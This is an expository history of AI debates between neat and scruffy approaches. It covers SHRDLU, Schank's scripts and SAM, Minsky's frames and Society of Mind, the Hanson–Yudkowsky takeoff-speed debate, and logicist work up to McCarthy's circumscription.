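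The conversation also shows a drawback of storing knowledge as procedures. When Winograd asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU replies that it doesn't know. When he tells it to stack up two pyramids, it tries, fails, and says that it can't. The scene contained no example to settle the first question, and SHRDLU could not examine its own programs for the answer. It could have used one declarative sentence, of the kind McCarthy wanted, for both the question and the command.

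SHRDLU could accept simple new rules in English. For example, it turned "I like blocks which are not red" into a theorem for proving that the user likes something. But it could not revise its own grasping program when told in English to clear the top of a block before picking it up. Winograd called adding this ability one of the most fascinating ways to extend the system, and it was much of what the advice taker was supposed to do. By about 1974 Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun another system on different principles.

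### Conceptual dependency

In the blocks world, most events are movements of a hand. Roger Schank wanted programs to understand stories about people, which describe similar events with thousands of different verbs. His conceptual dependency theory translates sentences into structures built around a few primitive acts, eleven of them in the version of 1977. Five are enough to follow most of a restaurant meal:

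| Act | What happens | Typical verbs |
|---|---|---|
| PTRANS | a person or thing changes place | go, carry |
| ATRANS | possession changes hands | give, pay |
| MTRANS | information passes from one mind or place to another | tell, read |
| MBUILD | a person forms a thought from others | decide, conclude |
| INGEST | a person takes something into the body | eat, drink |

Take "John gave Mary a book." The program reads "John" and holds on to it as a person. The dictionary entry for "gave" then creates an ATRANS with John as both the actor and the previous owner, and leaves places open for an object and a new owner. The entry also contains expectations: a person mentioned next is probably the new owner, and a thing is probably the object. "Mary" and "a book" fill the two places, and the result is:

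- act: ATRANS
- actor: John
- object: possession of the book
- from: John
- to: Mary

"Mary received a book from John" leads to the same structure. "John sold Mary a book" needs two linked structures, one for the book and one for the money. Schank's collaborators had to write an entry for every verb, but they could attach many of the inferences to the acts instead. A rule that the new owner has the object after an ATRANS covers giving, selling, sending and any other verb whose entry uses that act.

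### Scripts and SAM

These structures represent one event at a time. To connect events, Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* proposed the scripts that Abelson later defended. Its restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier) and four scenes. In the first, the customer enters, finds a table and sits down. In the second, the customer receives a menu, reads it, decides and orders. In the third, the customer receives the food and eats it. In the last, the customer asks for the check, tips, pays and leaves. The script explains why a story can mention "the waitress" without introducing her, since readers expect a restaurant to have one.

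Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, illustrate how a script fills the gaps in a very short story:

| The story | Events in the script |
|---|---|
| John went to a restaurant. | John enters. |
| | *He finds a table, sits down, reads the menu and decides.* |
| He ordered lasagna. | John tells the waitress his order. |
| | *The cook prepares the lasagna, the waitress brings it, John eats it, and she brings the bill.* |
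| Later, he paid and left. | John gives the cashier money and leaves. |

A reader told that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, then paid and left will infer that he ate the lasagna. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program that could use scripts to make this kind of inference. Such a program first turns "John went to a restaurant" into a PTRANS, a change of physical location. It uses the word "restaurant" to select the restaurant script and makes John the customer. It then matches the second sentence to the ordering event in the script and records lasagna as the food. When it matches the third sentence to paying and leaving, it fills in the events in between, including the customer eating the food, and so infers that John ate lasagna.

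A script includes alternative sequences of events, which Schank calls paths. A customer may order from a waitress or pick up food in a cafeteria, and may pay the waitress or a cashier. The paths rejoin at the essential events, eating and paying. One of SAM's demonstration stories includes neither event. John orders a hot dog, hears that there are none, asks for a hamburger, gets a burnt one and leaves. SAM answered that John had probably sat down, and that he had not paid because the hamburger had made him angry. The story doesn't mention his anger or the check. SAM drew both answers from a path that someone had written for bad food.

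The programmers also had to specify when each script applies. The word "restaurant" should not trigger the restaurant script in a sentence about delivering fuel oil to one. If a customer asks the waitress to yell at the chef, a separate script for complaining covers that event, and the restaurant script has to be able to call it. SAM's builders tested the program by giving it stories and asking questions about them. With other scripts, SAM could handle reports of car accidents. Schank concluded that people use their knowledge of a situation to guide their inferences, rather than making them at random.

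### The customer who ate the check

In his 1981 address, Abelson admitted that a prankster could easily give SAM a script in which the customer ate the check and gave the food to the cashier, and "nothing in the Script Applier would protest". The script would never match a realistic story, but he thought this was a very weak way to recognize an absurdity, and the prankster could also write a story to match. He added that POLITICS, a later program from Yale, was less vulnerable to such pranks.

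Abelson blamed the way the program was written rather than the theory, and insisted that scripts in the theory had always been tightly constrained. Events in a script must be causally linked, and what people do to each other, who is present, where they are, and which objects they use must also be consistent from scene to scene. It bothered him that the neats seemed to have taken over the idea of constraint when the Yale programs depended on so many implicit constraints. Schank's description of eating already requires the object to be food, so the theory provided a way to reject an edible check, but the program evidently didn't apply it.

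I think Abelson was right about the theory, but his example still weakens SAM as evidence for it. If the constraints are in the script writers' heads, a successful run shows that the writers understand restaurants but shows much less about the program. Wardrip-Fruin similarly argues that scruffy projects often contained more hand-coded human knowledge than their creators acknowledged.

### Testing scripts on people

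Schank and Abelson also offered scripts as a theory of human memory, which psychologists could test without a computer. Bower and colleagues asked 161 Stanford students to list about 20 things that people do in one of five situations. The 33 who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions, and only four of these were mentioned by only one student. This agreement depended on the instructions, since answers had varied a great deal when the researchers asked for a boring, completely ordinary story. In a second experiment, 30 students divided ten stories into parts and largely agreed on where one scene ended and the next began.

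The memory experiments are closer to what SAM does. Eighteen students read 18 short stories and about 20 minutes later wrote down what they remembered. Some stories were variations on the same script, such as visits to a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor. When students had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they recalled were script actions that the story hadn't mentioned. This rose to 31% with two stories and was 28% with three.

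Another 45 students rated how sure they were that they had read particular sentences, from 1 (sure they had not) to 7 (sure they had):

| Stories read from the same script | Actions in the story | Unstated script actions | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

People therefore do fill in unstated events, as the theory predicts. But the rise in the middle column is a problem for Schank's version, in which the reader's final representation of a story contains the whole script with the gaps filled in. If readers stored a separate, complete copy of the script for each story, a visit to the dentist should not affect their memory of a visit to the doctor. Bower and colleagues preferred a model in which readers store only the stated events, plus traces in a general script that both stories share. Schank moved toward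 smaller, shared structures around 1980.

Two further experiments tested the order of events. In the first, twelve students studied lists of actions in which a few were out of place. When they reconstructed the lists, they moved the misplaced actions about 48% of the way back to their normal positions. The second experiment, which measured reading times, had a weaker result. If one event in a script leads readers to expect the next, they should take longer to read a sentence when the story has skipped more steps before it. They took an average of 2.60 seconds with no skipped step, 2.73 with one and 2.68 with two, so they were slightly faster when no step was skipped, but skipping two steps instead of one made no clear difference.

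### Frames

Bower and colleagues describe scripts as a specific kind of frame. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, defined a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. Its top levels contain what is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots for details, and each slot can have conditions on what fills it, such as requiring a person. Most slots contain a default, a typical value that the program uses until more specific information replaces it.

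Suppose a program reads that Jane is going to a birthday party. The frame has slots for a host, a cake and presents, and the program assumes a cake although nobody has mentioned one. If the next sentence says that the host served ice cream instead, the program replaces the default and keeps the rest of the frame. (In an appendix Minsky used the need for this kind of approximate reasoning to attack logic, and the logicists answered him.)

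Minsky's most detailed example is a cube. A viewer sees two of its faces, A on the left and B on the right, and then walks to the right. A disappears, B becomes the left face, and a new face, C, comes into view. Minsky proposed a separate frame for each viewpoint, with slots that the frames share, so the program can keep its description of B and analyze only C. It also saves A in a slot for a hidden face, which lets it restore the first view without analyzing the cube again if the viewer walks back.

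The slots also help when a frame turns out to be wrong. Matching begins when partial evidence suggests a frame, in this case the cube. The program tests whether the frame is suitable, using its current goals to decide which conditions matter, and then looks for values for the slots that can't keep their defaults. The slot for C might require a cube face that shares an edge with B. It might also contain advice to consider moving to the right if C isn't visible, and to try the frame for a box lying on its side if C doesn't fit. A long rectangular face would fail the test, so the program would try the box next. Minsky wanted a network of links between similar frames to supply such replacements, so that a failed guess would help to select a better one.

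SHRDLU and SAM were running programs, but Minsky's frames paper was a proposal. He wrote that he was "pretending to have a unified, coherent theory", and he apologized for describing structures without the processes that would use them. He supported the idea with observations about how quickly people see and understand, and with recent progress in programs that analyze scenes. By the scruffies' standard this was weak evidence, because no program had shown that it could get from one frame to another when needed. The proposal was also vague, which made it easy to agree with. Schank opened his paper on scripts by saying that two researchers who both accepted frames might not agree on what a frame was.

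### Content first

These researchers still wanted general intelligence. Winograd listed generality among the most important requirements of a language system and warned against tricks that work for only one subject. He planned to keep knowledge about the subject separate from the rest of the program. PLANNER and the language for writing grammars contained nothing about blocks, so a programmer could write new theorems and definitions and keep the rest. He reported that others had already adapted the language programs to other uses.

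In their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, quoted in the Natural Language Understanding Wiki, Schank and Abelson argued that when the content changes drastically, the form should change too. They would generalize where they could, but would "not try to force generality where it seems unnatural". This fits Abelson's case for starting scruffy, in which the problem determines what is important, rather than the available method. On this view, people must represent a good deal of specific knowledge before they can discover which general principles they need.

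The obvious difficulty is the amount of knowledge such a program needs. Schank and Abelson, in *Plans*, conceded that nobody could write a script for every story. Schank's example is a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Few readers have a script for this, but they understand it at once and would understand it just as well if he wanted to be king.

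Schank responded by adding plans, which connect general goals with ways to achieve them. To use an object, a person has to find it, get to it and take it. If somebody else controls it, the person can ask for it, give a reason, offer a favor, offer something in exchange, threaten, steal or use force. The same methods apply to many other goals, such as winning votes. Schank expected a very small number of goals and methods to cover the plans people use, an ambition close to a neat's. But to choose among the methods, a program needs to determine such things as whether the owner wants something, what the owner fears, and whether the person who wants the object is honest. A few general plans can therefore replace many scripts only if the program has enough other knowledge to make that choice.

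## Does intelligence rest on a few principles or on many separate parts?

Schank's general plans still depended on much other knowledge. Marvin Minsky concluded more broadly from his work at MIT that no small set of principles, whether about plans, logic or learning, would be enough for intelligence, because he thought intelligence came from many different parts that make up for one another's weaknesses.

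Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the idea that intelligence rests on many separate parts to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. Using a camera and a mechanical hand, it had to look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. This took several years and hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp. No single method worked well even for seeing the blocks. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the image alone, and also needed knowledge about which kinds of objects were likely to be there.

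In the early 1970s Minsky and Papert began to describe the mind as a society of agents. Each agent is simple enough to understand, about the size of a subroutine, and none is intelligent by itself. Agents have no common language, so they interact mostly by switching each other on and off. One kind, the K-line, reactivates a set of agents that worked together on an earlier problem, so the mind can start a similar problem in a similar state. Minsky and Papert gave up on a joint book because they thought the ideas were not mature enough, and Minsky published *The Society of Mind* alone in 1986.

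### Minsky's argument

Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, put the case against unified theories most directly. It has two premises and a recommendation:

1. Evolution built the brain over hundreds of millions of years out of hundreds or thousands of specialized systems, and thinking is the work of all of them together.
2. Every way of representing knowledge is good for some purposes and bad for others. A mind that handles everyday problems therefore needs several, and a way to switch when one of them fails.
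3. AI researchers should take their cue from biology and not from physics. They should stop looking for the smallest possible set of assumptions and find out how to make many different methods work together.

Minsky illustrated the second premise with the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book." Schank's programs would turn this into a single structure, a transfer of possession. Minsky thought that a listener unconsciously produces many: a picture of the scene, a sense of how it feels to hand something over, a script for giving, the roles of the two people, their likely motives, and default assumptions about the book. The listener needs the motives to explain why Mary did it, and can use the picture to work out where the book is now.

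Which things count as similar also depends on the purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike to somebody who wants to sit down, but not to somebody who has to carry one upstairs. Minsky argued that a uniform notation can hide the similarities a program needs. Take four statements, A, B, C and D, and write AB for "A and B are both true". Three simple claims about them look like this when a program lists every combination that would make them true:

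| Claim | As a list of combinations | Shorter form |
|---|---|---|
| at least one is true | A or B or C or D | S(1) |
| at least two are true | AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD | S(2) |
| at least three are true | ABC or ABD or ACD or BCD | S(3) |

The expressions in the middle column share no terms, so a program that compares terms would find nothing in common. The last column contains the same information but makes the similarity obvious. A program searching its memory for a problem like the current one would find it only in the last column's notation.

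Minsky's other reason for wanting several representations is that a program with only one has no way to recover when it fails. Suppose a robot has three methods, each of which solves 70% of the problems it meets. If the methods fail independently, all three fail on only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of problems, while three copies of the same method would still fail on 30%. The benefit depends on how different the methods are, which is why Minsky wanted different kinds of representation and not just more rules of one kind.

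Minsky asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered that "the trick is that there is no trick". In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section near the end of *The Society of Mind*, he described the fallbacks people have when one method fails. They can try another method of the same kind, then a larger change of strategy, then an earlier version of the same ability left over from childhood, and finally a completely different family of abilities.

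But something has to detect that a method has failed and choose the next one. A single manager that could do this for every kind of problem would be a general problem solver, and it would contain most of what Minsky wanted to explain. He proposed instead that there are many managers, that each receives only a rough summary of its subordinates' work, and that other managers supervise it. This avoids relying on one clever manager but does not explain how such an organization reaches a good decision. *The Society of Mind* presents its mechanisms in fragments and at several levels of detail. Despite the book's popularity, few people had tried to implement much of the theory, according to Singh, so it was largely untested by the scruffies' usual standard of a running program.

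### What logicists and connectionists had in common

By 1990 neural networks were popular again, and newspapers presented them as the rival of AI programs that manipulate symbols. In his essay, Minsky accuses both camps of the same mistake, although the title seems to equate their dispute with neat versus scruffy. Logicists wanted to write common sense as logical sentences, and connectionists wanted to build intelligence from networks that learn. Both hoped to explain the mind as physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible.

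Minsky thought the logicists' approach was too rigid. A sentence of the form "for all X, P(X)" allows no exceptions or near misses. Outside mathematics, he argued, it can only be shorthand for something like "in this context, assuming P(X) will probably help with goals like G". Connectionists wanted networks with as little built-in structure as possible, so that they could learn anything equally well. Minsky replied that even a seemingly neutral network contains an assumption about which things are similar. He also expected such networks to have trouble with the nested phrases of ordinary language and with doing two unrelated tasks at once, because both tasks would use the same connections. He considered opacity the worst problem, because what a network has learned is spread over its numerical weights, where no other part of the mind can examine or reuse it.

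Minsky wanted to keep both approaches. He proposed supplementing each neat method with scruffier mechanisms that connect knowledge to its uses, and combining symbols with networks. He called consistency and provability proper concerns for when the subject was more mature.

Some connectionists hoped to avoid all this design work by training one huge network to do everything. Minsky admitted that this was possible in principle, since human brains were themselves the result of "one great learning-search". He objected to the cost, because evolution had needed a billion years and octillions of lives. Evolution is a poor guide to that cost, since it tries out random changes, while the training methods of 1990 could already calculate in which direction to adjust each connection. (Large networks have since learned to parse language and do many other things for which Minsky thought a uniform network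 would need extra architecture.)

His admission also weakens the argument from biology. Variation and selection, a simple, repetitive process, produced the brain's thousands of parts, so the number of parts in a finished mind is a poor estimate of how many ideas someone needs to make one.

### Nilsson's reply to the kludge challenge

Nils Nilsson had answered an earlier version of this argument in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001* (Nilsson, 1983). He defended a view of AI centered on declarative knowledge, with links to special procedures and data structures where a problem needs them. A year earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1982), he had compared the field to applied mathematics. He thought AI researchers should mostly study the general form of representations and leave the content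 to other subjects, with everyday common sense as a notable exception.

One challenge to this view was that intelligence might be a kludge, a patched-together solution with no overall plan. If so, it would have no general form to study. Nilsson gave two replies. The first was an analogy with mechanics. No real object moves without friction, but students learn the frictionless laws first and add friction later, because they would get nowhere if they started with every complication. A theory of ideal reasoning could be useful in the same way, even if no actual mind reasons ideally.

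Nilsson's analogy works if what the theory leaves out is a correction to what it describes. Friction slows a hockey puck a little, so the ideal law gives a good first estimate of where the puck will go. But air resistance largely determines how a feather falls. Minsky thought that minds were like the feather, and Abelson had made a similar point when he said that the physics of bat and ball would never explain a double play. The analogy doesn't determine which case minds resemble, but it does show that messiness is no reason to give up on ideal theories before trying them.

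Nilsson's second reply was that people are, to some degree, general. They learn chess, calculus and the rules of the road, and evolution can't have prepared a special mechanism for any of these. So something in the brain must work outside the tasks it evolved for. This counts against the view that the brain is only a bundle of fixed tricks, but not against Minsky, who expected generality to come from the way the parts combine and replace each other. There must still be some account of how they combine, and a neat could reasonably hope to find principles there.

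Nilsson concluded that scruffies belong at a field's frontier, where nobody yet knows what the problems are, and that neats should then codify what the scruffies find. Two years later, Chapman gave similar advice, that neat and scruffy work should alternate. In "Reconsiderations", a short article from 2005, Nilsson withdrew or modified some of what he had said in the address, and now acknowledged that many important parts of AI lie outside high-level reasoning. He still believed in building complete, integrated systems such as mobile robots, as he had in 1983 when he proposed a "computer individual" that would go on existing over time. This brought him closer to Minsky, because a robot that sees and moves has to combine very different methods.

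### Would a designed mind be messy too?

Even if Minsky is right about the brain, that doesn't show that an intelligent machine has to be built the same way. Evolution can't start over, because every intermediate animal has to survive, so old structures remain and new ones grow around them. Minsky himself described human brains as containing machinery from fish, amphibians and reptiles. He also listed the human brain's bugs, including superstition, unrealistic weighing of costs and benefits, and an inability to deal with exceptions. An engineer has no reason to copy an arrangement that exists only because of the brain's history. The first premise therefore supports the recommendation only if the brain's variety is useful, and the reason to think it is comes from the second premise, about the limits of every single representation.

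Aaron Sloman liked neat systems, but he thought he had a neat theory of why any working mind becomes scruffy. He sketched it in the newsgroup thread by Engelson and colleagues, and his argument doesn't depend on the brain's history.

Anything living in a complicated, changing and only partly visible world will form some false beliefs. Checking those beliefs for contradictions quickly becomes impractical, because beliefs that are consistent in pairs can still conflict as a group. For example, any two of the beliefs that Ann is older than Bob, Bob is older than Carol, and Carol is older than Ann are consistent, but all three together are not. A mind with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three to check, and some contradictions involve twenty beliefs or more.

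Finding a contradiction doesn't show which belief to give up, either, since any of the three claims about Ann, Bob and Carol could be the mistake. The mind also has to act quickly, so it stores its conclusions instead of working them out again each time. If one false belief leads to three stored conclusions, and each of these leads to three more, then after five rounds the mind contains 363 conclusions based on that belief. Removing the original belief leaves them all in place. Sloman expected that a mind could only repair such errors piecemeal, when they cause trouble, and that they would accumulate for most of its life. He suspected that this is one reason people aren't immortal, because it is easier to make new people, whose minds start out relatively free of these errors, than to keep repairing old ones.

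A program can record the reasons for each conclusion, which makes it possible to trace what a false belief has affected. But these records take up time and memory, and they don't show which belief is false. A better objection is that difficulty in the worst case may not matter much in practice. Minsky thought that theories of computational complexity in general gave too much weight to the hardest versions of problems. A mind might get by checking new beliefs only against closely related ones, although it would then miss some contradictions, as Sloman predicted.

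Even if Sloman's argument is right, it concerns the contents of a mind more than its design. A customer database can run on a short, provably correct program and still contain thousands of outdated addresses. Sloman's robot could likewise have one tidy method of reasoning and an increasingly untidy store of beliefs. That would disappoint a neat who wanted to prove that the robot's conclusions are true, but the robot would not need Minsky's hundreds of different mechanisms. Sloman (1996) addressed design in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, arguing that the overall architecture is the most important choice and that researchers can best answer questions about representation and inference once they know what the whole system has to do.

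### Bundy: neat techniques from scruffy programs

Sloman debated the subject in 1989 with Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh and recalled that Bundy was more optimistic about neatness. Bundy's papers from those years show that he was optimistic because he thought researchers could study AI neatly even if the programs they started from were a mess.

*The Nature of AI* (Bundy, 1983) was a reply to Schank, who had urged researchers to build complete systems for real tasks. Bundy agreed that somebody should, but warned that a field which built only large systems would "wallow in confusion". He said most AI researchers were investigating techniques, not making products or testing theories of human psychology, and that they could do so by "teasing out neat techniques from scruffy programs" as well as by writing new ones.

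*What kind of field is AI?* (Bundy, 1990) describes how a hand-built program can lead to a general technique, using the example of a program that invents Chinese recipes. The programmer imagines how one recipe might come about, writes code for that, tries it on other examples, and patches it until it works. Most projects stopped there, but Bundy wanted the programmer to go on and ask why the program works. It may contain a routine that searches existing recipes for a close match to the available ingredients. This routine is probably crude and full of details about cooking, so the next step is to write a clean, general version. Researchers can then prove things about the general version, measure its speed, compare it with other techniques, and try it on subjects besides food. Where it fails, they explore the new problem by trial and error and repeat the process.

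Bundy would judge a technique by whether its description is clear without the code, how widely and efficiently it works, how simple it is, and whether it is complete and correct. He thought the field badly needed such criteria. When he chaired the program of a major AI conference, referees disagreed about acceptance for more than half of the papers. Referees who were stricter than others on one kind of paper were more lenient on other kinds, so general strictness didn't explain the disagreement. Many programs also worked on little besides the example in the thesis that described them.

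So a neat theory can explain a messy machine. In biology, which was Minsky's own model, the short theory of natural selection explains organisms with countless odd parts. Sloman's neat explanation of scruffiness is another example. But a surgeon can't work out from natural selection where the appendix is, and even with a neat account of how minds form, researchers might still have to discover nearly everything about a particular mind piece by piece.

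The harder problem for Bundy is putting the techniques back into a large system. Even if each part of the MIT robot had been perfectly clear, the robot would still have needed a way to decide when to rely on its camera and when to rely on its expectations. Bundy recognized this and called for research on clean ways to combine small systems into big ones. Minsky meant his managers to do the same job by messier means. Neither could point to a system that had done it across the range of tasks a child can handle.

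### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the speed of progress

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studied the risks of advanced AI, debated in a long series of blog posts how suddenly AI would transform the world. If intelligence consists mostly of accumulated knowledge and many small tools, each improvement adds little, thousands of groups contribute, and progress is gradual and spread out. If it depends mostly on a few insights, the project that finds the last one could pull far ahead of everyone else.

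The size of the pieces affects how far one project can get ahead of its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that a highly capable AI needs 10,000 components of equal value. A project with 50 more than its nearest rival is ahead by 0.5% of the total. If the AI needs only five insights, the first project to find the fifth is ahead by 20%, and by far more if the other four are of little use without it.

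According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention providing a starting point for others over decades or longer. His main evidence was economic history. His first post in the collected debate imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that improve one another so quickly that it will eventually take over most of the world economy. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but even very important inventions have been small compared with the whole economy, and their benefits have spread well beyond their inventors. Hanson wanted to know why an investor should believe that UberTool's tools would be different.

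Hanson also had evidence from AI in Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand. Lenat had started it after building Eurisko, a program that discovered its own rules of thumb. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Hanson as saying Lenat concluded that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson allowed that other architectures might work better than Cyc's. But if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, he expected serious competitors to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations. Projects that could borrow most of what they needed would then stay close behind the leader, and refusing to borrow would not put a project far ahead.

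Yudkowsky gave little weight to Cyc. He thought that a program with a stored sentence about Socrates mostly contained labels that looked meaningful to the people who typed them. His own evidence came partly from human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has largely the same parts, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. That left little time for many complicated new mechanisms to evolve. A modest number of changes apparently made enough difference for humans to build cities and go to the moon.

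This is good evidence that ability need not grow in proportion to the number of parts. It is weaker evidence about speed, because humans with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before they built any cities. They accumulated the necessary knowledge slowly and passed it on, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Both views could be right about different parts of this history, since a small change in the brain may have allowed humans to accumulate a great deal of knowledge.

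Yudkowsky also argued that an AI could improve its own design, which a human brain can't do to any comparable extent, and then use the improved design to find further improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where a tiny difference in design could completely change the outcome. A reaction in which each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 neutrons in the next generation dies out, but at 1.0006 it doubles about every 1,155 generations, which takes very little time when generations are short. Hanson could accept the mathematics and still doubt that it applied to one project. The world economy is already a loop in which tools improve tools, and a project that relied only on itself would give up nearly all of the world's contributions.

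Yudkowsky expected a few insights to matter greatly, but he didn't think logic was one of them, and he was equally unimpressed by logic's opponents. His essay *Selling Nonapples*, published the month the debate began, discusses Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots, which consist of many small modules with no central plan or model of the world. When a leg hits an obstacle, the robot lifts the leg higher. Yudkowsky objected that "no central plan" describes a vast range of designs, most of which don't work, so the failures of central planning are little evidence for any particular alternative. Minsky's case has the same problem, because by 1990 many single methods and every combination anybody had tried had failed to produce general intelligence.

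How fast one AI project pulls ahead also depends less on whether intelligence rests on a few principles than people in the debate sometimes suggested. A few simple insights would be easy to publish and copy, so they could spread to many projects within months. If intelligence instead needs many separate parts, AI systems that take over the work of invention might produce thousands of small tools very quickly. Secrecy, cost and access to computers matter too.

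Both men later restated their positions. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still argued from steady growth, but he expected that growth to become much faster. He thought the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, would probably go through a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months. The current rate is just under 5% a year, while an economy that doubled every three months would become sixteen times larger in a year.

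Yudkowsky wrote that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued in 2008, because systems that generalize had needed surprisingly little architectural complexity and had improved quickly with more computing power. He also conceded that this made self-redesign a less necessary part of his original picture, since AI could become very capable before redesigning itself and might stay for a while at levels that are interesting but not superintelligent.

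Hanson's defenders can cite his remark that architecture is overrated, which sounds as if he predicted simple systems that learn a great deal. A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that this takes the remark out of context, since Hanson admired Cyc and seemed to expect custom engineering for each skill. The original passage, which is about Lenat, supports the reader, because the sentence after the remark is about coding knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to read and learn for itself.

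## Can common sense be written down in logic?

Lenat planned Cyc on the assumption that people can write down common sense. The logicists shared this assumption and also held that logic is the right language for it and that a program can use the result largely by deduction. Reichgelt (1987) lists Patrick Hayes, John McCarthy, Robert Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs and Drew McDermott as holding this position, though McDermott had just abandoned it by then.

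### Minsky's objections and Hayes's reply

In the appendix to his 1974 paper on frames, Minsky considers how to tell a program not to cross the road if a car is coming. A purely deductive program has to prove that no car is coming, and it hardly ever can, because there are blind driveways and speeding drivers. A PLANNER program can try to prove that a car is coming, and cross if it fails. This is sensible, but it isn't deduction, since failing to prove something doesn't show that it is false.

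Minsky's other main example is nearness. The rule "If A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C" sounds reasonable but fails when applied many times. On a street of 1,001 houses, each ten meters from the next, it implies that the first house is near the last, which is ten kilometers away. People stop using the rule after a few steps, and Minsky wanted to be able to give a program that advice. But in ordinary logic, adding statements never removes conclusions. If a programmer adds statements about which conclusions are irrelevant, the program still draws all of them, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Minsky also thought that the demand for consistency had done great damage. He tells of a mathematician who was warned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox, and who replied that he would not take that step.

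Hayes answered in *The Logic of Frames* (1979) that a frame is mostly first-order logic in another notation. The birthday party frame becomes a set of sentences such as "for every x, if x is a birthday party, then some y is the host of x". Each slot becomes a relation between the party and whatever fills it. Defaults don't translate, because "every birthday party has a cake" is false if even one party has none.

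This answers Minsky on what a frame can express. But he also meant frames to determine which facts come to mind together, and a list of sentences does not group facts this way. Moore replied for the logicists in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982) that a program can store its sentences in any data structure its builders like. One theorem prover of the 1970s kept its sentences in a graph whose links showed in advance which ones could combine, so it could find relevant facts at least as easily as a network of frames could.

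### Moore's three blocks

Moore, who worked at SRI, also made a positive argument for logic, using a puzzle. Three blocks, A, B and C, stand in a row. A is green, C is blue, and B's color is unknown. Is there a green block next to a block that isn't green?

There is a green block next to one that is not green. If B is green, it is next to C, which is not green. If B is not green, it is next to A, which is green. To see this, a person has to know that one of the two cases must hold, consider each in turn, and accept that some block fits the description without knowing which. As far as Moore knew, no AI system could do any of this unless its builders had based it explicitly on logic.

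Moore thought that most of first-order logic exists to describe situations that people know only partly. "Or" lets a person state that one of two things is true without knowing which. "Some" lets them state that something has a property without identifying it, and "not" separates knowing that something is false from not knowing that it is true. Partial knowledge can occur in any subject. For example, a doctor may not need to decide between two diagnoses if both call for the same treatment. The medical expert systems of the day handled such a case only if their builders had foreseen it and done the reasoning themselves.

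Moore admitted that the theorem provers of the 1960s had failed, but he blamed poor control of the search. Take the rule that a person is Jewish if their mother is. A program that works backward from the question "Is Ann Jewish?" asks about her mother, then her maternal grandmother, and never stops. If it works forward from the fact that this grandmother is Jewish, it reaches Ann in two steps. Other rules work better backward, so a program that uses every rule in the same direction will do badly on some of them. Like PLANNER's designers, Moore wanted to attach advice about direction to each rule or let the program reason about it, but he wanted to do so without giving up logic.

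Moore's argument is strong as a list of what a general program must be able to do. It gives less support to any particular kind of program, because he counted anything with these abilities as a logic. For example, a program could solve the puzzle by treating B as green, then as some other color, and checking the row each time. Moore would have called this deduction, but Minsky could have called it a heuristic.

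### The bird that turns out to be an ostrich

Minsky returned to the subject in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McCarthy's *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) reports Minsky's example. Birds can fly, except for ostriches, penguins, dead birds and birds with casts on their wings, and anybody can think of more exceptions. These are all still birds, so the sentence "all birds can fly" is false. Nobody can repair it by listing the exceptions, because nobody knows them all.

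The logicists' answer was nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Philosophers had studied such reasoning since the 1950s under the name "defeasible". According to *Defeasible Reasoning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, AI researchers rediscovered it around 1980 without knowing about the philosophers' work. Raymond Reiter published one version in 1980, McCarthy another, and McDermott and Jon Doyle a third.

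McCarthy's version is called circumscription. He introduces a new property, "prevented", which means that something prevents x from flying. In slightly simplified form, with ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", he writes:

1. bird(x) ∧ ¬prevented(x) → canfly(x)
2. ostrich(x) → bird(x)
3. ostrich(x) → prevented(x)
4. penguin(x) → prevented(x)
5. dead(x) → prevented(x)
6. prevented(x) → ¬canfly(x)

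With deduction alone this is useless, since line 1 amounts to "a bird can fly unless it can't". Circumscription adds the assumption that as few things are prevented from flying as the facts allow. More exactly, the program considers every situation that fits the sentences, which logicians call a model. It discards a model if another one prevents only some of the same things from flying and nothing else. In the models that remain, something is prevented from flying only if it is an ostrich, a penguin or dead:

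prevented(x) ↔ ostrich(x) ∨ penguin(x) ∨ dead(x)

Here ↔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or".

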